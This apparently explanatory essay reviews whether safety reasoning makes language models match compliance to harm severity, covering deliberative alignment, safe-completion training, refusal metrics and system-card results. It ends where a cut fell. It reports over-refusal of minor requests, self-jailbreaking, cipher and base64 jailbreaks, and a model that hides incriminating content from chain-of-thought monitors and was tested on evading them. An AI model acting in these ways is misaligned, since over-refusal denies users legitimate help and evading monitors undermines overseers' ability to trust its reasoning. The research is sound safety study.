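# Does explicit safety reasoning make language models scale their compliance to the severity of harm?

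## What it means for compliance to follow severity, and how a reasoning model decides

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text piece by piece in reply to a user's request. Most requests are harmless, but a few would help someone do damage, from forging a parking permit to engineering a pathogen. Developers train their models to refuse some of these requests. A model can then make two kinds of error. Over-refusal is refusing a request it should have answered, and unsafe compliance is giving harmful help it should have withheld.

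Many leading models are now reasoning models, which write a chain of thought to work through a request before answering it. Some developers train these models to apply written safety rules in the chain of thought. The question is whether this reasoning makes a model match its help to the severity of the possible harm, by answering harmless requests fully, giving limited answers to borderline ones, and refusing dangerous ones.

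Published results are mixed. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, trained OpenAI's o1 to reason over the company's safety rules before answering. They reported that it wrongly complied and wrongly refused less often than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without a chain of thought. On StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to attempts to trick a model into complying with requests it should refuse, o1 scored 0.88 and GPT-4o 0.37. On XSTest, which consists of harmless questions containing alarming words ("how do I terminate a python process"), o1 scored 0.93 and GPT-4o 0.88. But Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, tested 19 reasoning models and found that switching reasoning on made mid-sized models safer but led larger ones to give more usable harmful detail. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that open reasoning models were much worse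 than OpenAI's o3-mini at refusing unsafe requests.

Part of the conflict comes from comparisons that change several things at once. o1 differs from GPT-4o in both its chain of thought and its safety training, so we can't tell from comparing them which one caused the difference in their behavior. A model can also, on average, rarely refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones while still treating every harmful request alike. It helps to distinguish the reasoning itself, the safety training, and any severity scale the developer has built into the rules or the training scores.

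### How training produces a refusal

Safety training mostly comes after a model has learned to generate text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example requests paired with good replies and adjust it to produce similar replies. For a reasoning model, the examples can include chains of thought. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, each reply gets a numerical score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

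The score can come from a reward model, which developers train to rate replies, or from a judge model, a language model given grading instructions and often the safety rules. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a setup in which the reward on harmless prompts averages a reward model's helpfulness rating with a judge model's check for refusals. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two judge models and found that they agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance in borderline replies (0.356).

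Distillation means training one model on text that another produced, and it is an efficient way to pass reasoning skill from a large model to a small one. Guan and colleagues used a variant called context distillation. They put the safety rules into the prompt, collected the resulting chains of thought and answers, deleted the rules from the prompt and trained the model on what remained. This taught the model to recall the rules without having them in the prompt.

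Those rules make up the content policy: the developer's written account of what a model may, must not or may only partly answer. OpenAI's policy for the o1 generation sorted requests into those to answer, those to refuse and those that call for a safe-completion, an answer that gives what help the policy allows and leaves out the dangerous detail. A question about suicide as a subject gets an ordinary answer, while a user in crisis gets support and no methods. Whether such a policy contains a severity scale is another matter. The excerpt on illicit behaviour that Guan and colleagues published gives violent and non-violent wrongdoing separate labels, then disallows advice on both. A model that followed this excerpt perfectly would refuse to help forge a parking permit as flatly as it refused to help plan a killing. (o1 did refuse a question about making a disabled parking placard.)

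A reasoning model's chain of thought partly shows how it decides whether to refuse a request. Gao and colleagues cut chains into short passages and labelled each one. A typical safe chain contains a guess at the user's purpose, then a statement that the request breaks a law or norm, then a move towards a harmless alternative. An unsafe one goes straight from the guess to the harmful content, sometimes with a warning added afterwards. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* reports that models in DeepSeek's R1 family usually refuse if their reasoning ends in a judgement that the request is unsafe, and answer if it ends in a judgement that the request is safe or never mentions safety. Models without a chain of thought usually either refuse immediately or don't refuse at all.

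The extra text lets a reasoning model correct a hasty first reading. For example, when a user sent o1 a jailbreak (a prompt built to get round a model's refusals) in a simple letter-substitution cipher, o1 decoded the request in its chain of thought, identified the trick and refused. The extra text also allows self-jailbreaking, in which a model identifies a request as harmful but then reasons its way to answering it, without any trick by the user.

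### Three abilities that can come apart

Severity-calibrated compliance means helping less, or requiring more evidence of good intent, as the potential harm of a request grows. To do this, a model needs three abilities.

Most safety tests measure whether a model can **tell harmless requests from harmful ones**, usually by counting refusals, but recognising harm and refusing are distinct even inside a model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that in ordinary chat models, internal activity at the end of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. Slightly later, at the formatting markers that follow the instruction, it clustered by whether the model would refuse. Removing those markers cut one Llama 3 model's refusals of harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9%. These models had no chain of thought, so the result is only suggestive for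 reasoning models.

Researchers do not share one way of ranking harmful requests by severity. Gao and colleagues label a query low risk when it concerns an individual and lacks actionable detail, medium when the harm targets a group, and high when the query promotes systemic harm or wide dissemination. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) held a protein-design task constant and changed the target, from a human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen to one from an organism or toxin on the most restricted lists. A model's compliance could follow one of these scales closely but not the other.

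**Limiting the detail of an answer to fit the risk.** A model can also give a partial answer instead of fully complying or refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two prompts that ask for the same electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 supplied them in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. Given the engineering version, GPT-5 withheld the numbers, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template with no values.

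Yuan and colleagues blame the older model's behaviour on training that focuses on the user's apparent intent. That seems right for dual-use requests, which have plausible legitimate uses but could enable harm if answered in detail, because the danger lies in the detail and an honest user may need only some of it. *FalseReject* (2025) accordingly scores "safe partial compliance" as a separate category and counts it as a success on both toxic and benign prompts. A reply that is less harmful than its prompt doesn't by itself show that a model can comply partially and safely. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) compared human severity grades for prompts and replies. They found that 61% of replies were less harmful than the prompt, 36% were equally harmful and 3% were more harmful, but the safe replies included generic refusals barely relevant to the user's request.

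### An illustrative decision rule

A little arithmetic makes the idea exact. The rule below is an illustration, and no claim that any model computes it. Let

- *p* be the chance that the person asking has bad intent,
- *b* the benefit of the answer to an honest user,
- *u* the help the answer adds to a wrongdoer, beyond what he could get elsewhere,
- *h* the harm he is trying to do.

Refusing scores zero. Answering brings an expected benefit of (1−*p*)·*b* and an expected harm of *p*·*u*·*h*, so the model should comply when

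(1−*p*)·*b* > *p*·*u*·*h*.

Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *b* > *p*·(*b* + *u*·*h*), and so the model should comply as long as *p* stays below the threshold

*p*\* = *b* / (*b* + *u*·*h*).

If *b* = 1, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.20, for a mild request with *u*·*h* = 4, and 1/100, or 0.01, for a grave one with *u*·*h* = 99. Suppose the wording of each request suggests the same 5% chance of bad intent. The mild request has an expected benefit of 0.95 and an expected harm of 0.20, so the model should help. The grave request has the same expected benefit but an expected harm of 4.95, so the model should refuse.

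A third option is to limit detail by giving only an outline. Suppose an outline is worth 0.4 to an honest user, compared with 1 for a full answer, and gives a wrongdoer a fiftieth as much help. At 5% suspicion, an outline for the grave request has a net value of about 0.28, compared with 0 for refusing and −4.00 for answering in full. For the mild request, an outline is worth about 0.38 and a full answer 0.75, so withholding detail would still be over-refusal.

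The rule also implies that severity should affect the decision only when the user's intent is in doubt. If the user says he means harm, *p* is 1, the benefit term vanishes, and the model should refuse anything that would help him, whether the harm is serious or minor. Refusing all openly malicious requests is therefore not evidence against severity calibration, which has to be tested on requests where the intent is unclear.

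Several published frameworks weigh similar quantities. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* lists likelihood, scale and "technology contribution" among its factors, which correspond roughly to *p*, *h* and *u*. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) is a closer match. It rates a request on how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how risky the attack is, how much the answer would help defenders, how technically complex the request is, and how often legitimate users would make it. The paper includes pairs of requests that differ in only one property, where a possible policy would allow one and refuse the other. *UtilityBench* (2026) is a looser analogy. It gives each wrong answer its own penalty, so two models with equal accuracy can differ in value, but it deals with whether a question is answerable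 rather than with misuse.

The rule is crude. It assumes that a refusal does no harm beyond the lost benefit, which is false for someone in crisis. Its inputs are guesses, and if the grave request were ten times worse than assumed, *p*\* would drop from 0.01 to about 0.001. Since everyone who types the same words should expect much the same answer, *p* is the share of those people who mean harm, which a model cannot observe from one conversation.

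A chain of thought might still improve the estimates, by decoding a disguised request (which raises *p*) or by working out that the same facts are in any textbook (which lowers *u*). It might also make them worse. In self-jailbreaking, the model seems to lower *p* without new evidence. Reasoning alone cannot settle how much weight to give an honest user's convenience against a stranger's injury. That weighting has to come from the content policy, the training reward, or habits the model picked up in earlier training.

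### Why one refusal rate is not enough

Many evaluations report only the share of requests a model refuses. The invented figures below show how little we might learn from that number. Each of the three models gets 100 requests in each of four tiers and refuses 200 of the 400.

| Refusals per 100 requests | Harmless | Mild harm | Serious harm | Catastrophic harm | Overall refusal rate | Youden's J |
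|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 50% | 0.67 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Model C | 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 50% | 0.67 |

Model A's compliance follows severity, while model B's decisions are unrelated to it. The overall rate does not show this difference, but Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, does. For refusals, J is the refusal rate on dangerous requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. It is 1 for a model that refuses every dangerous request and no harmless one, 0 for a model that refuses both equally often, and negative for a model that refuses harmless requests more often. With the three harmful tiers pooled, model A refuses 200 of 300 dangerous requests and no harmless ones, so its J is 0.67.

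Weidener and colleagues found gaps of this kind in real models. In their tests, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of all prompts, the most of any model, while xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 46.3%. Kimi's J was 0.038 because it refused the benign prompts almost as often as the riskiest ones. Grok's was 0.787, the highest in the study.

J still cannot show whether a model ranks harmful requests by severity, because it pools everything dangerous into one group before counting. Model C refuses every mildly harmful request and helps with 80 of the 100 catastrophic ones, yet its J equals model A's. Comparing only the top tier with the harmless one would separate A from C, but it would leave the order of the tiers in between unknown. J also gives a lapse on a catastrophic request the same weight as a lapse on a mild one in the same group, which violates the decision rule.

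The score also depends on which requests the tester calls dangerous. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got a J of 0.132 when the dangerous set consisted of research prompts about high-risk organisms and toxins, and 0.922 when it consisted of openly harmful requests. On those research prompts, Gemini complied fully 16.2% of the time and partially 64.3% of the time, but J is based on refusals, so both count the same. To see whether a model helps less as the harm gets more severe, a tester needs the refusal rate at each tier and a grade for how much the remaining answers reveal.

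## Training a model to reason over written safety policies

A developer who wants a model to help less as the potential harm grows could write that rule into the content policy, then train the model to follow the policy closely. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues developed for OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, is one way to do that training. It teaches the model the wording of the policy and trains it to reason from that wording before answering. Whether the model then adjusts its help to the severity of harm depends heavily on what the policy contains.

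Guan and colleagues wanted to fix two weaknesses of earlier safety training. A chat model without a chain of thought has to respond at once, even in hard cases, and it is not trained on the text of the safety rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people who know the rules label or rank answers, and the model has to infer the rules from their choices. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier method, a model uses a list of principles to criticise and revise its own drafts, but training includes only the revised answers and preferences derived from the principles, not the criticism. Deliberative alignment, the method Guan and colleagues propose, includes the model's reasoning in training.

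Pasting the policies into every prompt would be simpler, but OpenAI's detailed policies are too long to fit together in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Each runs to between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Even a shortened version slows down every answer, usually without benefit, since a person asking for a recipe doesn't need the model to consult the rules on extremism. The model may also overlook the relevant passage.

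### From policy text to training examples

The process starts with a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, with no safety data. Guan and colleagues also used a set of conversations, each ending with a user's message and labelled with a safety category, such as erotic content, harassment, illicit behaviour, self-harm or regulated advice (including medical and legal questions).

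Each conversation came with a policy text matched to its topic. For a conversation about illicit behaviour, the text contained the full policy on that topic, summaries of the other policies, and guidelines on the style of the reply. This saved space, and the model also attended more to the relevant rules than when it received all the policies in full.

They then put the conversation and the policy text into one prompt and asked the model for the best answer that followed the policy. They told the model to analyse a proposed answer for compliance, correctness and helpfulness, cite only the relevant passages, and decide whether to refuse, safe-complete or comply. They also told it to keep this analysis out of the final answer. As a result, the model quoted rules and reasoned from them in its chain of thought without mentioning them in its answers.

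Guan and colleagues then filtered the examples. They discarded malformed outputs, then gave a judge model the conversation, the chain of thought, the answer and the matching policy text. The judge scored each example *k* times, and they kept only the lowest score because any single reading might miss a problem. They trained only on examples whose lowest score was high.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one reading misses a given flaw 30% of the time. If the readings were independent, four of them would all miss it only 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of the time. More good examples would also be lost. If one reading wrongly marks down a good answer 10% of the time, at least one of four will do so 34% of the time. That loss is acceptable when a model can easily generate more examples. But the readings aren't independent, because a judge that misapplies a rule in one reading will probably misapply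 it in all four.

The filter doesn't necessarily favour refusals, because the judge rates helpfulness as well as compliance and can mark down a needless refusal. This depends on the judge detecting needless refusals and policy violations equally well. Some examples also came with a note on the ideal response, which was written by a person or another model and was sometimes wrong. Guan and colleagues presented this note to the judge as another AI's opinion and asked it to agree or disagree with reasons, so that it could use the note without assuming it was correct.

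They completed the context distillation by deleting the policy text from the prompts and fine-tuning the helpful-only model on what was left, mixed with ordinary training data for other skills. No person wrote any of the chains or answers.

### Why the judge does not see the chain during reinforcement learning

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the judge again uses the policy to score the model's responses to safety-relevant prompts, but this time it sees only the answer.

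Guan and colleagues hid the chain of thought to avoid putting direct pressure on it during reinforcement learning, and so reduce the chance of encouraging deceptive chains. Rewarding reasoning for looking good would teach the model to write reasoning that looks good, and the model might learn to cite the right rule and profess the right concern while something else determined its answer.

This protection is partial, because the first stage trains the chain directly by having the model imitate chains the judge has approved. The second stage shapes the chain only through the answers it leads to. This leaves the chain freer to reflect what the model is doing, but the reward in this stage doesn't depend on whether the model cited the right rule, or whether its answer follows from the rule it cited. A model can misread the policy, correctly refuse and still receive the full reward.

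OpenAI used the fine-tuning stage for all its o-series models but added this reward only for o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI trained the earlier o1-preview without it, which matters when comparing its scores with theirs.

### What the illicit-behaviour policy teaches about severity

The policy excerpt on illicit behaviour sorts content into five labels, K0 to K4.

| Label | Content | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
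| K0 | No stated intent to do wrong, and no advice on how to do it | Allowed |
| K1 | Classifying, rewording or giving the history of material that contains such intent or advice | Allowed |
| K2 | A stated intent to commit a wrong, or a confession of one | Allowed |
| K3 | Advice or instructions that help with non-violent wrongdoing | Disallowed |
| K4 | Advice or instructions that help with violent wrongdoing | Disallowed |

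The ruling changes only once on this apparent severity scale, between K2 and K3, where writing about wrongdoing gives way to helping someone do it. A history of a massacre is therefore allowed, but a guide to dodging parking fines is not, because OpenAI's definition of wrongdoing here includes acts punishable only by a fine.

K3 and K4 both end in refusal, and even the wording should be practically the same, although the step between them looks more like a step in severity. Under the style guidelines, a hard refusal should contain a one-sentence apology and a one-sentence statement that the model can't help, which the model may combine, and nothing else, not even a suggestion that the user see a professional.

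Even if OpenAI attached different replies to K3 and K4, the two labels would be a poor scale of severity, because they are based on the kind of harm rather than the amount. The policy defines violent wrongdoing as wrongdoing that involves physical injury to a person, so advice on starting a fistfight is K4. Advice on emptying the savings accounts of ten thousand pensioners is K3, though it could do more harm.

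o1's chain of thought on the disabled parking placard shows what a model learns from such a policy. It guesses that the user wants a forgery, classes this as help with wrongdoing, recalls that such requests must be refused, and refuses. At no point does it consider how much damage a forged placard does. Under this policy it has no reason to, because the answer would be the same.

The decision rule from the previous section shows roughly how much value is lost when a policy uses one threshold for both mild and grave requests. Under that rule, a mild request was worth answering if the chance of bad intent was below 20%, and a grave one only if it was below 1%. If the developer sets the single threshold at 1% to keep the grave request safe, the model will also refuse every mild request with a chance of bad intent between 1% and 20%. At 10%, each of those refusals gives up a net value of 0.5.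 If the developer sets the threshold at 20%, the model will answer a grave request at 10%, for a net value of −9.0. A cautious developer will choose the lower threshold and accept considerable over-refusal of mild requests.

Still, a judge model can apply the flat rule more consistently than a graded one, and a user gains nothing by persuading the model to use a milder tier if both tiers end in refusal. OpenAI published only excerpts of its policies, with passages cut, so the full versions may draw finer distinctions.

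Some of its other policies call for different kinds of answer. In the self-harm policy, a user who expresses a wish to die gets the label S3, which calls for a safe-completion, while a user who describes recovering from past self-harm gets S1. The distinction depends on the user's state and the kind of reply that would help, which differs from giving less detail as the danger to others grows.

So the illicit-behaviour excerpt taught o1 to label requests by severity but attached no consequences to the labels. This limit comes from the policy, and the same method could teach a better one. Guan and colleagues argue that learning to follow today's policies precisely builds the skill of following any policy, including a future one where the stakes are much higher. If OpenAI split K3 into petty and serious offences and allowed outlines for the petty ones, the same pipeline could generate and filter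 examples and train the model on them. However, none of the paper's main results separates K3 requests from K4 requests, so they can't show how well the pipeline would teach such a scale. Guan and colleagues wrote in OpenAI's announcement that the method makes responses "appropriately calibrated to a given context", but they had much less evidence that it teaches models to weigh harms than that it teaches them to choose the right type of response.

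### The results of 2024

Guan and colleagues compared three o-series models with GPT-4o. OpenAI has since replaced all four, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the method's reputation is based on them. In every row, 1 is a perfect score.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult disallowed requests from real users | 0.80 | 0.934 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
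| Toxic conversations from WildChat | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Jailbreaks (StrongREJECT) | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Harmless questions with alarming words (XSTest) | 0.88 | 0.976 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Transformation requests | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Other requests the policy allows | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Hard-refusal style | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Self-harm safe-completion style | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
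| Regulated-advice safe-completion style | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The jailbreak result is the most impressive. StrongREJECT combines 60 forbidden requests with 35 jailbreak techniques, giving 2,100 prompts per model. The reported score counts only the most effective tenth of techniques for each request, so it is close to a worst case. Because the jailbreaks sometimes caused grading errors in the automatic grader too, 35 trained reviewers graded the answers of o1, GPT-4o and two competitors by hand, and their grades supported the automatic scores.

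The gain on transformation requests is more informative about reasoning over rules. OpenAI lets its models translate, summarise or analyse text that a user supplies, even if they may not write such text themselves. GPT-4o wrongly refused 72% of these requests, and o1 only 11%. In one example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of a sentence that requests a story about bestiality. o1's chain of thought begins with the policy's strictness about such content and includes doubt about whether the exception for transformations applies. It then turns to the fact that the user wrote the sentence and only wants it in another language, and o1 translates it.

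A model may handle such a request correctly if it can recall an exception and check whether it applies, but it will fail if it just reacts to alarming words. The exception also makes sense under the decision rule, since translating a text the user already has usually adds little to what they could do with it (a low *u*). But o1 reached the answer by applying an exception someone else had written, not by estimating the harm.

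o1 over-refused less than GPT-4o on all three tests. It refused 16% of requests that the policy allows, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. The difference was smaller on XSTest, where the scores left little room for improvement.

o1-preview complicates the picture. It wrongly refused only 2.4% of XSTest questions, compared with 7% for o1, and it also did slightly better on other allowed requests. It even gave fewer unsafe answers to the difficult disallowed requests, 6.6% against o1's 10%. o1 was far better at resisting jailbreaks and handling transformations. OpenAI had added the policy-based reward between the two models, so it is tempting to say that the reward bought resistance to tricks at the price of a few more wrong refusals. The two models differ in other ways as well, however, and the worse result on disallowed requests doesn't fit that story. What the table does rule out is the simple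 account in which each further dose of policy training improves both kinds of error.

The safe-completion scores overstate the improvement even more. OpenAI rewrote its safe-completion guidelines between o1-preview and o1, then graded the older models against the new version. The jump from 0.04 to 0.92 on self-harm therefore mostly reflects which models had been trained on the new style. Hard-refusal scores improved more modestly, from 0.69 for o1-preview to 0.79 for o1, and Guan and colleagues suspect that the added reward was responsible.

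Comparisons with other companies' models show why over-refusal and harmful compliance need to be judged together. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.94 on XSTest, slightly above o1, but only 0.05 on StrongREJECT. A model that refuses very little can easily avoid over-refusal. o1 did well on both tests, which is the strongest evidence that its training taught it to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. These results don't show whether it also distinguishes among harmful requests.

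### How much of the gain comes from the reasoning

The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 does not establish what caused the improvement. Guan and colleagues also ran more controlled experiments on a variant of o1-mini, a smaller o-series model, using a reduced training setup.

In the first experiment, Guan and colleagues trained one version of the model with no safety data, one with safety data only in fine-tuning, one with it only in reinforcement learning, and one with it in both stages. The version with safety data in both stages did much better than the version with none on disallowed content, response style and jailbreaks. The other two fell in between, so both stages contribute. Guan and colleagues believe that fine-tuning gives the model a habit of reasoning about safety, and that reinforcement learning then teaches it to do so effectively.

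In this experiment, which held the underlying model fixed, safety training reduced harmful compliance but increased over-refusal. This is only weak evidence against the claim that policy reasoning reduces both kinds of error, because a model with no safety training rarely refuses anything, so almost any safety training will add some wrong refusals. A better test would compare policy reasoning with conventional safety training on the same model, which the experiment did not do. Still, the result means that o1's lower over-refusal compared with GPT-4o may be due as much to a more capable model, or to GPT-4o's clumsy earlier training, as to reasoning over policies.

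The experiment also lacks a version that gets the same safety training but answers without a chain of thought. All four versions reason before answering, so the experiment shows that safety training matters for a reasoning model but can't show how much the reasoning adds.

A fifth version had no safety training but received policy text in its instructions at run time. It behaved less safely than the fully trained model and, in many cases, than the version with fine-tuning alone. It had particular trouble with response style. Guan and colleagues conclude that teaching the policies during training is more reliable than supplying them at run time.

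This seems right in practice, but the comparison is uneven. Nobody knows a request's category in advance when a model is in use, so the run-time version got summaries of all the policies, while the training examples drew on the full text of the relevant one. A model given the full relevant policy at run time might have done considerably better. Guan and colleagues relied on this to build their training data. They gave an untrained model the full relevant policy, and enough of its answers passed the judge to train o1 on.

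They also checked whether the trained model recalls the right rules. They extracted the sentences in each chain of thought that mentioned a policy, a guideline or what was allowed, and had another model identify which policy category those sentences came from. The share of prompts where the identified category matched the true one was as follows:

| Ideal response | No safety training | Full training |
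|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Safe-completion | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Compliance | 0.09 | 0.54 |

The low figure for compliance is not concerning, since a model rarely needs to cite rules when a request is plainly fine. The 0.75 for refusals is more interesting because it means the model cited no policy or the wrong one on a quarter of the requests it should have refused. The test was also lenient. A chain of thought that merely noted that illegal content isn't allowed counted as citing the policy on illicit behaviour, which is how a model with no safety training could score above zero.

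More importantly for severity, the test checks only whether the chain of thought recalls the right policy category. A chain that recalls the illicit-behaviour policy but then confuses K3 with K4, or otherwise misapplies the policy, still counts as a success. The test shows that training put the rules into the model's reasoning, but not whether those rules determined the answer.

A test on unfamiliar inputs gives better evidence that the model learned something general. Guan and colleagues trained one version on safety data with all non-English and encoded text removed, then tested it on jailbreaks in other languages and in encodings such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. For encodings, they disguised each of 250 forbidden requests in several ways and counted a success only if the model refused every disguised form. The version trained without non-English or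 encoded safety data scored 0.97, against 0.95 for the fully trained version and 0.65 for a model with no safety training. In other languages, the scores were 0.69, 0.68 and 0.44, in the same order.

The model had evidently learned to apply its safety training to requests in forms that training had never covered. But the test measured only refusal. It included no disguised harmless requests, so a model that refused everything in base64 would get a perfect score on the encoding half.

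The experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning varied how much computation o1 could spend on its chain of thought. With more computation, o1 did better on StrongREJECT and followed the style guidelines for regulated advice more closely. Its over-refusal rate and its adherence to the style guidelines for hard refusals and self-harm stayed roughly flat. Guan and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard the tasks are. StrongREJECT combines several tricks, and the guidelines on regulated advice are complicated and have fewer training examples than those on self-harm. A hard refusal is two short statements, so more reasoning will not improve it much.

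This is decent evidence that, once the policy training is in place, reasoning itself helps a model recognise disguised harmful requests and follow complicated instructions. Longer reasoning didn't make o1 noticeably better at recognising that a harmless request was harmless. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it helps a model distinguish serious harms from minor ones when its policy treats them the same.

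### What OpenAI reports about its current models

OpenAI publishes a system card, a document describing a model's training and safety tests, with each major release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says in its short section on training that reasoning lets OpenAI's models follow "specific guidelines and model policies we've set", and that this makes them more helpful and harder to trick. OpenAI had used the same sentence about GPT-5. The section on Astra doesn't name deliberative alignment or list its steps, so it confirms that OpenAI still uses the idea but doesn't show how much of the 2024 pipeline remains.

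OpenAI now tests its models on difficult conversations drawn from real use, because its older tests had become too easy to reveal differences between models. It built the new set around cases that existing models were getting wrong, so the error rates don't reflect ordinary traffic. OpenAI reports that Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on these tests. It also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, is more helpful with legitimate ones, and adds fewer judgmental caveats.

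This is the same double improvement that Guan and colleagues claimed for o1, on harder tests and against stronger rivals, but its cause is no easier to identify. OpenAI credits Astra's better resistance to jailbreaks to new training techniques, and it now trains its models against automated attackers that search for weaknesses. In one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training, which guards against Astra having memorised the attacks. But none of this separates the effect of reasoning over policies from the effect of training against automated attackers.

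OpenAI's main score, the safe completion rate, is still coarse. It measures how often a model's response and actions stay within the safety policies, so a flat refusal and a well-judged partial answer both count as safe. OpenAI also tests some high-severity situations separately, using long conversations about self-harm or violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. Astra improved on these tests as well. They measure whether the model notices danger that builds up gradually, which requires estimating intent and risk from context.

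Two other changes bring OpenAI's practice closer to the decision rule. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more readily and treat a wider range of dual-use requests with caution when OpenAI has flagged the user as potentially high-risk. In the rule's terms, a higher *p* leads to less help. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for users under 18 on subjects such as eating disorders and dangerous challenges, where the same answer may do a younger person more harm. Both adjustments depend on who is asking, and they can work without ranking the harms themselves more finely.

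The Astra card is also relevant to OpenAI's reason for hiding the chain of thought from the judge. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. Some of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the chain. A chain that cites the right rule is now weaker evidence than it was in 2024 that the rule produced the answer, though these findings don't show that Astra's reasoning about safety policies is insincere.

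Progress since then hasn't been steady either. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. This is a crude severity distinction, with one boundary for high-risk requests and another for everything else.

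## Rewarding answers according to how severe their harm is

The policy on illicit behaviour that OpenAI taught o1 had a single cut-off between writing about wrongdoing and helping with it. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5. This training still teaches a model to recall the content policy and reason over it before answering, using the pipeline that Guan and colleagues built. Yuan and colleagues changed the kinds of answer the model learns to give, the policy on wrongdoing, and the reward, which now depends on how serious a violation is.

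### Why OpenAI moved away from refusals

This reward was meant to fix a weakness seen in the pair of pyrotechnics prompts described earlier. When the request read like an engineering exercise, o3 gave the specifications, but it refused to give the same specifications when the wording was blunter.

o3's chains of thought show where the difference arose. For the engineering wording, the published part of the chain identifies a technical calculation and goes straight on to plan a concise answer. For the blunt wording, the chain identifies instructions for using an explosive or incendiary device, recalls that the policy disallows them, and concludes that o3 must refuse.

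So o3 reasoned in both cases and applied its policy correctly in the second. But it judged the request by how it looked, so anyone with a bad purpose could get the specifications by rephrasing. For the engineering wording, GPT-5's reasoning starts from what the answer would contain. It classifies the specifications as highly actionable instructions on explosives, and GPT-5 leaves the numbers out. Yuan and colleagues print GPT-5's reply to that wording only, so the example doesn't establish that GPT-5 treats the two wordings alike. The new behaviour also makes GPT-5 less useful than o3 to a licensed pyrotechnician.

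### Three kinds of answer and a new threshold

During fine-tuning, the model learns to choose among three ways to respond. It answers directly when a request is harmless. When the policy restricts a subject without forbidding it, the model gives a safe-completion, which here means general guidance without actionable detail. When it can't safely give even partial help, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests something constructive.

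OpenAI's older training already used safe-completions for self-harm and regulated advice, so Yuan and colleagues simplify a little when they describe it as a choice between complying and refusing. The new training extends safe-completions to information about wrongdoing. It also encourages the model to suggest alternatives when it refuses, which the style guidelines for o1's hard refusals had ruled out.

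In one published training example, a user asks whether a friend is right that they could pay for gum and walk out with earbuds in their bag. In its chain of thought, the model classifies this as actionable help with theft, which the policy disallows. It then declines, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds. As with o1 and the parking placard, the chain of thought doesn't mention how little the earbuds are worth.

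OpenAI also rewrote the policy on wrongdoing. The old version disallowed "advice or instructions", and a model was supposed to refuse any prompt that sought them or came too close to doing so. The new version disallows "meaningful facilitation", which means an answer that would make a harmful act materially easier to commit. An answer can do this through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data or help with ideas. A model may give general information even on criminal subjects, such as a broad description of commonly known ways to steal cars.

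This threshold is close to the quantity *u* in the decision rule from the first section, which is how much an answer helps a wrongdoer beyond what he could get elsewhere. It is a better basis for a decision than the request's topic or tone. However, the published description doesn't lower the threshold as the crime gets worse. A model that followed it exactly would treat car theft and mass poisoning the same way, allowing a general overview and withholding a working plan, unless a separate policy on weapons or biology set tighter limits.

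Under the policy's one rule about intent, the model should politely refuse a user who clearly states an intention to do harm, such as blowing up a building, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. The decision rule gives the same result when *p*, the chance of bad intent, is 1.

### The reward and what it tolerates

In reinforcement learning, two reward models each read the prompt and the final answer and give a score from 0 to 1. As in deliberative alignment, they don't see the chain of thought. One score, *s*, is for safety. It is 1 if the answer fully complies with the policy, 0 if the violation is severe or definite, and somewhere in between if the violation is borderline and minor. The other score, *h*, is for helpfulness (in the decision rule, *h* stood for harm). The reward is the product of the two:

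*r* = *h* · *s*.

An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's underlying goals indirectly, through relevant alternatives and a well-explained refusal. The second way lets the model still do so when a full answer would break the policy.

The scores below are invented, for a single dual-use request.

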